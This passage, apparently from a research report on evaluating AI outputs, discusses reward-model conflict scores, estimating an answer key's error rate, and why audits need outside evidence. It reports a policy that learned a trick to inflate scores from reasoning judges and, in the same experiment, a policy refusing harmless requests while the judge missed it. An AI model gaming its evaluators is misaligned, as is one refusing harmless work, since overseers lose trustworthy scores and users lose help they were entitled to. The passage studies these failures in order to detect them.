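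Liu, Khajavi and colleagues report better alignment on two tasks, even with a biased reward model. But their method assumes that agreement between a strong policy and the reward model carries little risk. If the policy is likely to write a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly, the conflict score is close to zero and nobody reviews the response. Length may also distort the score, because every extra token lowers a response's total probability. A long response with a high reward will tend to look like a conflict whether or not anything is wrong with it.

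**Estimating the key's own errors** means treating the key as one more fallible source. With A, the key and a third independent source that is 80% accurate, the pairwise agreement method described earlier correctly estimates the key's accuracy at 90%. With A, B and the key, it estimates the accuracy of the key and B at 100% and that of A at 86%, so it counts the key's errors as correct answers.

An outside estimate of the key's error rate is more useful. If experts recheck a random sample and find that the key is wrong on a share $k$ of the items, a source with independent errors that agrees with the key on a share $m$ has a true accuracy of

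$$\frac{m-k}{1-2k}$$

For A this gives an accuracy of (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 95%. For B it gives 112.5%, which is impossible. Any source that agrees with the key more often than the key is right must share some of the key's errors, so B's perfect score should be treated as a warning. The recheck is enough to reveal this problem, even if the whole key isn't corrected.

### Evidence from outside the sources

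Comparing sources cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. This limit applies to adjudicating their disagreements, adding another similar standard, estimating reliability from their agreement, and building a range of rewards with MIRD. The experts who recheck a sample can also make the same mistake. Finding it takes information that none of the sources used.

Mathematics offers some unusually clear examples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues check a formal statement by looking for a specific counterexample or for a proof that its assumptions can't all be true. Either one shows that the statement is flawed, even if every reviewer approved it. An unexpectedly easy success is also worth investigating. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof for the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which revealed that this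 version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended.

In most other areas, developers need to keep auditing what the policy produces, because a single audit can come too early. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, probably because the policies had learned an effective trick. Inspecting the responses at step 500 might have revealed little.

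An audit, like any trusted sample, also has to include hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest.

An auditor with the same limits as the original evaluator can miss the same errors, even when it examines fresh outputs. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the held-out judge scored new responses throughout training and misjudged them, while people who read the responses could see that the policy was refusing harmless requests. In the installation example, the record itself was incomplete, so an auditor would have to check whether the software runs.
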